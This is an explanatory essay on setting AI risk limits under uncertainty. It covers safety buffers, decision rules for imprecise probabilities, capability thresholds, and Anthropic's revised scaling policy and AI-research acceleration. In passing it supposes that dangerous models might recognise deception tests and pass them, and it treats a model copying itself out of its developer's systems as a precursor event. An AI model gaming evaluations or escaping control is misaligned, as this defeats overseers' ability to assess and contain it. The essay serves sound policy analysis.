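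This arithmetic was sound, but nobody could check that a test really gave a sixfold warning. That would require knowing what a model with six times the effective compute can do, and usually nobody has built one yet. The pass mark was also a matter of judgement. In a draft test of whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help, the warning triggered if the model passed half the tasks. Anthropic described 50% as a cautious choice that put the buffer into practice, but the share of tasks passed and the gap in effective compute are measured on different scales.

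Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to predict the precise buffer a model needs. The company replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect test results, and a requirement to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. It kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month one to six months.

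A large distance from the threshold can make up for poor testing. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team admitted that there had been significant "under-elicitation", meaning that testers had not drawn out everything a model could do, but added that the model was far enough below the thresholds that better testing would probably not have shown it crossing them. This kind of margin shrinks as models improve. METR notes that by 2025 the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had all decided that these models might have reached a threshold for biological risk, and had added safeguards as a precaution.

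In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those already covered. It also stopped implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one of the company's reasons was that crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. A numeric buffer strengthens this incentive because it triggers those measures earlier and is easy to attack as overcautious. Williams and Freund prefer the new reports to a promise the company might not have kept, but point out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

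Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still uses the word "buffer". It sets "alert thresholds" that should flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The passages that describe the buffer give no size for it. Google may test more often or change the threshold if progress makes the buffer inadequate. It may also update the threshold if a model trips an alert but still seems far from the critical level. Such an update is reasonable if the alert was badly placed, but an outsider who does not know the size of the buffer cannot tell whether Google is correcting a mistake or reducing the margin.

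### Why a margin on a score is not a margin on risk

These buffers are measured in computing power or test scores, while a risk limit applies to the probability of harm. Suppose that one amateur a year tries to kill at least 1,000 people with an AI's help. The attack has 20 steps, and a test measures the chance that the AI gets an amateur through each one. If the steps are independent, the yearly risk is the test score raised to the power of 20.

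| Score per step | Yearly risk (per 100,000) | Compared with the limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.3 | About a thirtieth |
| 60% | 3.7 | About a third |
| 63% | 9.7 | Just below |
| 68% | 45 | 4.5 times |
| 75% | 320 | 32 times |
| 90% | 12,000 | 1,200 times |

The system reaches the limit at a score of about 63%, so a cautious developer might set its threshold ten points lower, at 53%. If the true score is 53%, the risk is about a thirtieth of the limit. But if weak testing has understated the score by 15 points, the true score is 68% and the risk is 4.5 times the limit. If risk rose in proportion to the score and reached the limit at the same point, the same error would put the system only 8% over the limit.

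If testing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, a system that scores 53% has a median risk of 0.3 in 100,000 but a mean risk of about 26 in 100,000, more than two and a half times the limit. Most of that mean comes from the small chance that the true score is above 70%. A developer cannot choose a sensible safety margin in points without knowing how steeply risk rises with the score, and METR warns developers that there is no clear mapping from test scores to real-world harm.

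The same problem affects tests of safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's August 2025 policy set a limit of less than 1 in 20 on how often its model answered restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If each rephrasing of a question is an independent attempt with a 1 in 20 chance of success, a user who tries 100 times has a 99% chance of getting an answer. A safety factor of two would lower the rate to 1 in 40, but the user would still have a 92% chance.

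A company could put the margin on the risk itself. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests that companies define their thresholds by yearly risk before safeguards, and set the threshold for one level of safeguards a hundred times below the threshold for the next. If the higher threshold were 1 in 10,000 a year, the lower would be 1 in a million. The thresholds would then be in the same unit as the limit, but the company would need a risk estimate for every model, with all its uncertainty. If a model's median risk were just below 1 in a million and its error factor were 100, it would fall below the lower threshold, but there would still be almost a 5% chance that its risk was above the higher one.

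## Decision rules when no single distribution is justified

Applying a safety factor requires an estimate to multiply, and testing the mean or the 95th percentile requires a full probability distribution. Sometimes assessors can defend neither. Suppose they agree only that a system's yearly risk lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, a range that contains the running example's limit of 1 in 10,000.

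The official could turn this range into a probability distribution by treating all parts of it as equally likely, but the result would depend on the scale. If every value is equally likely, there is a 99% chance that the system breaks the limit, and the mean risk is 0.5%. If every tenfold band is equally likely, the chance is 50% and the mean is 0.11%. The evidence favours neither scale. Some decision theorists therefore work with the range itself, which they call an imprecise probability, meaning a set of probabilities used when the evidence does not justify a single one.

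### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the other. A player bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random and wins $100 for being right. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix. No single probability can explain this. Preferring the known urn for both colours implies that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

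Ellsberg's explanation was that people also care about "ambiguity", which depends on how much information they have, how reliable it is and how much their sources agree. Ambiguity should be high where evidence is scarce or experts' expectations differ widely, as they do about AI catastrophes. Many reasonable people kept to their choices after thinking the contradiction through, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms the choices violate.

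### From the worst case to a weighted average

The standard worst-case rule comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. For each option, a person calculates the expected utility under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest figure. The person then chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. Utility here is a number for how good an outcome is. In symbols, with *C* as the set,

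value of an option = min over *P* in *C* of E_*P*[utility].

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if following this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, but one concerns hedging. It requires that someone who is indifferent between two gambles like a mixture of them, in known proportions, at least as much as either one. For example, a player who tosses a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on has a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever it contains.

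The rule allows a system only if every probability in the set is within the risk limit. Here the highest is 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit, so the system fails, and would fail even if the lowest were zero.

Ellsberg thought that considering only the worst case would ignore whatever evidence there is about the probabilities. A softer rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed, averages the best and worst cases. If the worst case gets a weight of *w*, the system passes when

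*w* × 1/100 + (1 − *w*) × 1/1,000,000 ≤ 1/10,000,

which requires *w* to be no more than about 1%. Ellsberg's own rule averages the worst case with the person's best estimate, and gives the estimate more weight the more the person trusts it. If the best estimate is 1 in 100,000, the system passes only if that estimate gets at least 99.1% of the weight. Ellsberg used 25% in an illustration, which would put the system at 75 times the limit. With a range this wide, both averages work much like the worst-case rule unless the official is almost certain that the worst case can be ignored.

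### Adding weights and a dislike of ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, allow a person to find some probabilities in the set more plausible than others. One of their examples is a manager who hears different chances of success from several experts and has a view of how credible each one is. The value of an option *f* is

V(*f*) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(*f*)])].

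The inner expectation is the option's expected utility if one candidate distribution, π, is right. The weights μ reflect how plausible each candidate is, and the function φ expresses the person's attitude to not knowing which is right. If φ is a straight line, the person ranks options by their average expected utility across the candidates, weighted by μ. If φ curves so that low values count for more, the person is averse to ambiguity.

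Suppose an official gives 99.5% weight to a risk of 1 in a million and 0.5% to a risk of 1 in 100. Let utility be −1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let φ(*x*) = −e^(−α*x*)/α, which Klibanoff and colleagues derive for constant ambiguity aversion. The official then treats the system as if it had a known risk of ln(E_μ[e^(α*p*)])/α, where *p* is the possible risk and E_μ is the average using the official's weights.

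| Aversion to ambiguity, α | Equivalent known risk (per 100,000 a year) | Verdict at a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 5.1 | Passes |
| 100 | 8.7 | Passes |
| 200 | 16 | Fails |
| 1,000 | 470 | Fails |
| Infinite (the worst case) | 1,000 | Fails |

The verdict changes at an α of about 125. At that level, a small increase in risk counts 3.5 times as much when the risk is 1 in 100 as when it is close to zero. An official would struggle to explain to a developer why α should be 200 instead of 100. Aversion to ambiguity can only raise the equivalent risk, so a system whose mean risk exceeds the limit also fails under this rule.

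### Robust control

Engineers who design control systems know that their model of a machine is only approximately right, so in robust control they design for the worst model that is close to their own. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) connected this practice to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. In both cases the decision-maker prepares for the worst member of a set, but in robust control that set is every model within a chosen distance of a baseline.

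The usual measure of distance is relative entropy. For an event with probability *p* under the baseline and *q* under the alternative, it is

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

*D* is how strongly one observation, such as a year with or without a disaster, favours the alternative on average when the alternative is true. It is measured in nats, units based on the natural logarithm. The table uses a baseline risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. The last column shows how many years of records it would take, on average, to favour the alternative by 20 to 1.

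| Risk under the alternative | Relative entropy (nats) | A fair coin moved the same distance | Years of records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00014 | 50.8% heads | 21,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0036 | 54% heads | 830 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.059 | 67% heads | 51 |

Two models can be as close as a fair coin and a slightly biased one, yet a small risk can be a hundred times higher under one than the other. A rare event almost never happens under either model, so the two nearly always predict the same thing. The system in the example fails if the official allows for any distance between models above 0.00014 nats.

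Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), suggest using statistical tests of this kind to decide how far from the baseline to look. An official could include every model that the available data can't rule out. With four years of records, those would include a model with a risk of about 9% a year, so hardly any system could pass.

Hansen and Sargent also describe a second version with no fixed limit on distance. The person considers every alternative but subtracts a penalty that grows with its distance from the baseline. The worst case then shifts probability towards bad outcomes, by a factor that grows exponentially with how bad they are. Suppose the penalty leads the official to treat a risk of 1 in 100,000 as 1 in 1,000. If the disaster were twice as bad, the official would treat the same risk as about 1 in 11.

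### How much error a decision survives

Other methods start from a decision and look for the errors that would overturn it. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed one called info-gap theory. The analyst starts from a best estimate, widens the range around it, and records how wide it can get before the worst case violates the requirement. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a system with a best estimate of 1 in 100,000 still complies when the true risk is ten times the estimate. A system at 1 in 50,000 complies only up to five times its estimate, so the first is more robust.

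This method ranks systems but does not pass or fail them. To get a verdict, a regulator must set how large an error in the risk estimate a system has to tolerate, and the test is then the same as a safety factor of that size. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician, has objected that the method searches outwards from an estimate that may be badly wrong. In the example, the top of the assessors' range is a thousand times the best estimate, so tolerating a tenfold error gives little assurance.

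Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, relies less on a best estimate. Analysts simulate a plan in many possible futures, look for what the futures in which it fails have in common, and change the plan to cope with them. In a 2010 article, Lempert and David Groves described applying this method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in part of Southern California, without needing agreement on how likely a drier climate was. They found that the agency's long-range plan could become very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain seeped into the groundwater. Letting the agency update the plan as conditions changed eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes. A strategy that also expanded groundwater storage and water recycling early eliminated more than 80%.

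An official could study an AI system the same way. In the invented attack described earlier, an attacker must complete four independent steps to kill at least 1,000 people. Suppose nobody knows whether attackers will try once every five years or 20 times a year. At the lowest rate, the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year if the AI gives attackers more than a 15% chance of success at each step. That threshold falls to 8.4% at two attempts a year and 4.7% at 20. The official could therefore approve the system on condition that its safeguards keep the chance below 4.7% a step, without settling how often attackers will try. The developer would still have to show that the safeguards meet this condition and that the steps are independent.

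A third approach ranks sets of probabilities by confidence. People can be more confident that a probability lies in a wide range than in a narrow one. The philosopher Brian Hill proposed that the stakes should determine how much confidence a decision needs, and therefore which range to use. In 2021, Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg adapted the idea for decisions that draw on several scientific models, and illustrated it with insurance pricing based on hurricane models.

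Suppose assessors have low confidence that an AI system's risk is between 5 and 50 in a million, medium confidence that it is between 1 and 200 in a million, and high confidence only in the full range up to 1 in 100. If the limit is 100 in a million, the system passes a worst-case test when the stakes require only low confidence, fails by a factor of two when they require medium confidence, and fails by a factor of a hundred when they require high confidence. The official would presumably want high confidence where mass deaths are possible, so this approach is most lenient for low-stakes risks, where AI limits matter least.

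### Who draws the set

Under the worst-case rule, whoever sets the top of the range of risk estimates decides whether a system complies. If the limit is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000, a developer whose highest estimate is 1 in 20,000 can pass its own system, and a critic can reverse that result by adding one risk model that gives an estimate of 1 in 1,000.

Klibanoff and colleagues identify a related problem with the worst-case rule. A person's set of distributions may be large because they have little information or because they strongly dislike ambiguity, and their choices don't show which. A developer found noncompliant under this rule could not tell whether the official had found evidence of danger or was just being cautious. The smooth model separates the two, because assessors can supply the candidate distributions and weights while the official chooses φ. But it needs the weights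 that the assessors could not agree on.

A regulator could instead publish a standard for admitting estimates to the set. One precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's test for alternative models, which requires broad acceptance among experts and a sound basis. One expert's high estimate can also dominate an arithmetic mean, but the official can give that estimate less weight. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a model with a risk estimate of 1 in 100 and a weight of 0.1% adds only a tenth of the limit to the mean, whereas under the worst-case rule that model alone would make the system fail.

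### When free information is unwelcome

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that people who follow such rules will sometimes pay to stay ignorant. Their example uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mix. A player can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow" to win $10. A worst-case player prefers "red or yellow", which has a known two-thirds chance of winning, because the chance for "black or yellow" could be as low as a third.

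Suppose that someone will tell the player whether the ball is yellow before the player chooses. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of black is between a third and 100%, and the chance of red is between zero and two-thirds, so the player will bet on black. With the information, the player therefore ends up with "black or yellow", whose worst-case value beforehand is $3.33. Without it, the player has "red or yellow", worth $6.67. The player can foresee this, and so would pay up to $3.33 not to be told.

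An official could face the same problem. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI system is harmless and an even chance that its yearly risk is 1.8 in 10,000. Its overall risk is 0.9 in 10,000, which meets the limit. A new test for deception then becomes available, and half of all systems pass it. Nobody knows whether dangerous models usually fail the test or usually recognise that they are being tested and pass. Whatever the result, the chance that this system is dangerous could then be anything from zero to 100%. Its worst-case risk is therefore 1.8 in 10,000, which exceeds the limit whether or not the system passes the test.

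Defenders of these rules have several replies:

- Marciano Siniscalchi's approach is for people to anticipate their later choices and plan around them. This avoids inconsistent plans, but it is also what leads the player to pay for ignorance.
- Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that people update their sets in whatever way keeps their original plan optimal. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that two people with the same evidence and the same starting set would then hold different beliefs because they had made different plans.
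- Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed how to enlarge a set so that plans stay consistent. In the AI example, this would mean failing the system before the test as well as after it. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, warn that the method can produce a degenerate decision problem for people who also worry that their models are wrong.

A regulator can remove part of the problem by listing the required tests in advance, so that officials can't choose to skip any. Developers would still have a reason not to invent new tests whose meaning is unclear. A rule based on the mean doesn't create this incentive, because the mean stays at 0.9 in 10,000 when averaged over the test's possible results.

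### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow is the range from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Immediately afterwards, they offer you a second bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees $5, so it would be foolish to reject both. Someone with a precise probability would never reject both, because the first bet is attractive below 60% and the second above 40%. But someone whose probability is the whole range could see each bet as optional and turn both down.

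Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the worst-case rule against this argument, and Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains the reply. A player using the worst-case rule would reject the first bet if it were offered alone, because its worst-case expected value is −$5. But the player knows the second bet is coming. After accepting the first, accepting the second guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves a worst-case expected value of −$5. The player therefore expects to accept the second bet, and so accepts both. Elga has conceded this point.

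Mahtani argues that people with imprecise probabilities bet unstably. That would undermine the reply, which depends on players being able to predict their own later choices. The objection has less force against a regulator, whose published rule makes later decisions predictable. Elga's argument is also about ideal reasoners, and Elga allows that the worst-case rule might serve as advice for people who are not ideal reasoners. An agency is clearly not an ideal reasoner when its experts disagree.

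As with the two bets, an official who judges an AI system and a defensive tool separately could reject both on their worst cases, even if approving them together would be safe.

### The worst case of refusing

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule compares the worst case of each option, including refusing a system. Suppose that infectious diseases will cause anything from zero to 50 expected deaths a year, and that an AI system would halve the number. The system also carries a risk of up to 1 in 100 a year of an event that kills 1,000 people, which adds up to 10 expected deaths. The worst case is 25 + 10 = 35 expected deaths if the system is allowed and 50 if it is refused. The rule therefore favours allowing a system that might exceed the limit a hundredfold. If the event would kill 10,000 people, the worst case for allowing the system rises to 125 expected deaths, and the rule favours refusal.

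Ellsberg expected people who use such rules to favor the status quo, because its risks seem familiar and fall within what looks like a narrow range. He added that the range may look narrow because people ignore "some treacherous possibilities". An official who estimates a wide range of risk for the new system should therefore examine the risks of doing without it just as carefully.

Even if the legislature weighed the benefits when it chose the limit, it may have had typical benefits and risks in mind. An official who applies the limit to the worst case adds caution the legislature may not have intended.

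### Which rules a regulator could apply in public

A regulator who applies a rule in public has to publish the rule's inputs before seeing any system, so that developers and critics can check the verdict. The table lists what each rule requires to check one system against a limit.

| Rule | What the regulator must fix in advance | Needs an agreed utility function? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The standard for admitting an estimate to the set | No |
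| Weighted best and worst | That standard and the weight | No |
| Robust control, fixed distance | The baseline and the distance | No |
| Info-gap | How to make the best estimate, and the error to survive | No |
| Robust decision making | The model and the range for each input | No, if failure means breaking the limit |
| Confidence-ranked sets | The confidence each kind of harm requires | No, if the law lists the kinds of harm |
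| Robust control with a penalty | The baseline and the penalty | Yes |
| Smooth ambiguity | The weights and φ | Yes |

Most of the rules don't need a utility function, because the limit concerns a single kind of harm and everyone agrees that a higher probability of it is worse. The last two rules need one because their results depend on how bad the disaster is. Every rule needs one when the official compares allowing a system with refusing it, since that means weighing deaths against cures, income and convenience.

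Among the rules that need no utility function, the worst-case rule is the easiest to explain, but it would block nearly every advanced system, because one admissible model that puts the risk above the limit is enough to block a system. Robust decision making seems more useful for AI because it gives the developer a list of conditions to meet instead of a refusal. But it can't determine whether a system complies if no safeguard keeps the risk below the limit in every plausible future. The official then has to decide how much weight to give the bad futures, which amounts to judging by the mean risk again.

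## Using capability thresholds in place of probabilities

Most AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds instead of a maximum acceptable probability of harm. A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. For example, a company might require filters that block dangerous answers on any model able to guide an amateur through making a virus. An official can then check a test score and a list of safeguards, which people dispute less than the chance of a thousand deaths. But the chosen ability, cutoff score and filters keep the risk within a limit only if certain assumptions about probability are right.

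### From a risk limit to a test score

Suppose a regulator wants to replace the running example's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year with a capability threshold for biological attacks. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | What the regulator decides | What the regulator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | Half of the 1 in 10,000 is for biological attacks by amateurs | Everything else the system might do fits in the other half |
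| Harm scenario | An amateur uses the AI to make and release a virus | One attempt every five years |
| Capability | The AI can talk an amateur through the laboratory work | With that help, 1 attempt in 200 kills at least 1,000 people |
| Test | A score of 80% on laboratory questions | A model with the ability always reaches 80% |
| Safeguard | Filters on the AI's answers | The filters stop 95% of attempts |

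Without filters, the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. The filters cut it to 1 in 20,000, which is the share of the limit the regulator allowed. But if amateurs actually try once a year, the risk is 2.5 in 10,000 even with the filters working as planned, or two and a half times the whole limit. The test can also miss the ability. If there is a 10% chance that a model with the ability scores below 80%, and so goes on sale without filters, that adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk.

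An advantage of a threshold over a separate risk estimate for each model is that the regulator makes the difficult guesses once, before any company has a product at stake, and other experts can correct them. The drawback, as with an AI version of the carbon budget, is that the relation between capability scores and harm changes over time, and outsiders can't update the threshold if the regulator published nothing else.

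### A recommendation from 2024

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first define risk thresholds, meaning limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, and use them to help set capability thresholds. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. The computing power used in training is a poor guide to risk, but companies can measure it early, so the paper recommends using it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

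They argued that starting with the risk makes it harder for a company to talk itself into a higher level later, because it has named an acceptable one in advance. A risk limit also lets a company drop a safety measure that doesn't work, because the commitment is to the result. But they accepted that AI risk estimates were still highly unreliable and that a limit might tempt companies to produce artificially low ones. They therefore wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and to play a larger part if the estimates improved.

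The estimates have improved somewhat, since SaferAI's curves now link particular test tasks to attackers' chances of success. But the companies have mostly not taken the first step, which is to define a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, scored twelve developers' published policies against 65 criteria. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which the study takes to be the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

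SaferAI based its scoring criteria on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and it scored what the policies promise, which may differ from what the companies do. A low total is therefore weak evidence that a company is careless. The result on risk tolerance is harder to excuse, because a company can write down a tolerance before anyone knows how to measure the risk. If it hasn't said how much risk it will accept, outsiders can't tell whether a capability threshold is too high or too low. Vague wording now has legal consequences too, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

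### Limiting an event that comes before the harm

Nobody can estimate the harm that rocks brought back from Mars might do. The rocks probably contain nothing alive, and if they do, nobody knows whether it could survive on Earth or hurt anything. In 2012 a European Science Foundation study group therefore recommended a limit on the chance of release, which would come before any harm. The chance that a mission releases even one unsterilised Martian particle 0.01 micrometres or more across should be below 1 in a million. Earlier planners had used 0.2 micrometres, roughly the size of the smallest cells, but the group chose a smaller size to include things like viruses.

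Engineers can work with this limit because they can estimate how often a seal leaks or a capsule breaks on landing without knowing any Martian biology. Martian life cannot harm the Earth unless some of it gets out. So if the engineers are right that the probability of a release is below 1 in a million, the probability of a disaster is too, even if every release would be disastrous.

An AI regulator could do the same for any event that must happen before a disaster can. If a certain kind of catastrophe requires a model to copy itself out of its developer's computers, keeping the chance of such an escape below 1 in 10,000 a year also keeps that kind of catastrophe within the running example's limit. This could suit a powerful model that a company uses only internally. It does not work for a chatbot sold to the public, because a user can do harm without the model escaping. The regulator would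 then have to use a later event, such as a terrorist group obtaining a biological weapon, which Koessler and colleagues mention as a possible way to define severity. The chance of that event is much harder to calculate than the chance of a leaking seal.

### Ruling an ability out and ruling it in

A capability test can be designed to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that it has one. A "rule-out" test is easy enough that a model with the ability would almost certainly pass, so failing it is good evidence of safety. A "rule-in" test is hard enough that only a dangerous model is likely to pass.

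Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. A dangerous model passes the easy test 99% of the time and a harmless one 40% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 0.4%. If it passes, the chance rises to only 38%, so the company has neither shown that the model is dangerous nor ruled it out. Suppose also that a dangerous model passes the hard test half the time and a harmless one 1% of the time. A model that passes the easy test and fails the hard one still has about a 24% chance of being dangerous, if the two results are otherwise unrelated.

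The company's policy has to specify what happens when the ability has been neither ruled in nor ruled out. This model gets safeguards if the policy requires them until the ability is ruled out, but not if it requires them only once the ability is ruled in. By the earlier formula, applying safeguards at 24% is right if wrongly leaving them off is more than about three times as bad as wrongly adding them.

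Anthropic faced this decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not determined that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one of its trials, plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high when their writers had access to the model as when they had only the internet. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise, so it switched on its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters on the model's answers and tighter security against theft.

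Writing a plan is easier than carrying one out in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. About half could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

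The trial suggests that written tests overstated how much these models would help an amateur, but it does not show that Anthropic was wrong to add safeguards. The percentages correspond to four people succeeding in one group and five in the other. Numbers that small are compatible with AI help nearly tripling the success rate or cutting it by more than three-quarters, so the trial would have failed as a rule-out test for a large effect. It also took place in the summer of 2025, and the models on sale in December 2026 are far more capable. Such trials take months, so their results will usually describe models that companies have already replaced.

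### Loosening the link in Anthropic's policy

A threshold restrains a company only if crossing it has consequences. In 2025 the consequence was manageable, because Anthropic could add filters and still sell the model. Later thresholds required protection against the world's best-funded attackers, or else a halt. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and loosened the link between the thresholds and its promises.

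The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains this as a collective action problem. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry-wide recommendations, a developer whose models cross a threshold should make "a strong argument" that the models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

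The policy promises delays in two situations. If Anthropic has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make the strong argument. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions or delay until it can. Otherwise, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It therefore makes no firm promise to delay in a close race against at least one careless competitor, which it describes as likely enough to prepare for.

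Suppose five developers' systems each carry a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year, twice the running example's limit. If one developer withdraws its system, the total falls only from 10 to 8 in 10,000, and it may not fall at all if its customers move to a riskier rival. Each developer can truthfully give this as a reason to continue, so all five do. A limit on each system exists partly to stop this reasoning. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards collectively.

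Critics of the February rewrite also objected that the promise to stop had been the main point of the policy. Some people had relied on it, including when deciding where to work, and critics argued that a promise isn't really a promise if the company can rewrite it whenever keeping it becomes expensive. Defenders answered that the company had always expected to revise a new kind of policy, and that the policy's supporters had hoped governments would turn such promises into rules for everyone, which did not happen. The defenders may be right about the politics, but this doesn't answer the objection about reliance. For an official, a voluntary threshold can't replace a limit, because the company can change what it must do after crossing the threshold.

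Anthropic has kept one safeguard against abuse of the new reasoning. If an argument about competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the risk report.

### A threshold for automated research

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. The company considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI capabilities are progressing, or it expects them to progress, at twice the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example of the second condition, a year's normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase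 in training compute, so doubling the rate would bring two years' progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI help only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere and keeps progress steady. AI could therefore be doing a very large share of the research without crossing the threshold.

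Measuring progress has been as hard as defining it. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) reviewed the report's argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion of "very low" risk because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it based on the report alone.

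In the August report, according to a summary in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk "low" with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that the models scored too high for the tests to register further improvement. A saturated test hides gains in ability, so it misleads in the opposite direction from the written biology tests. METR has the same difficulty, and a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

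In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

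A tiny difference can decide whether a threshold of two counts as crossed. If 1.97 were an unbiased estimate with a typical error of 10%, there would be about a 44% chance that the true figure was above two. Comparing the median with the threshold would then suggest that it had not yet been crossed, but a company that had to rule out a crossing would have to treat it as crossed.

METR's November review, mentioned earlier, found that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that it was plausible the early-warning threshold had been crossed. Both findings can hold because the threshold measures the speed of research, and faster research is not itself a disaster. An official who treated the threshold as a risk limit would have failed models that METR considered safe enough. But relying on the company's public answer of "not yet" could have led the official to miss the warning.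 A crossing mainly means that estimates of risk will go out of date faster, so the official should ask for new ones more often.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day as the review, with most of its strongest evidence redacted. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, the assessment found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year, and that automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace had continued.

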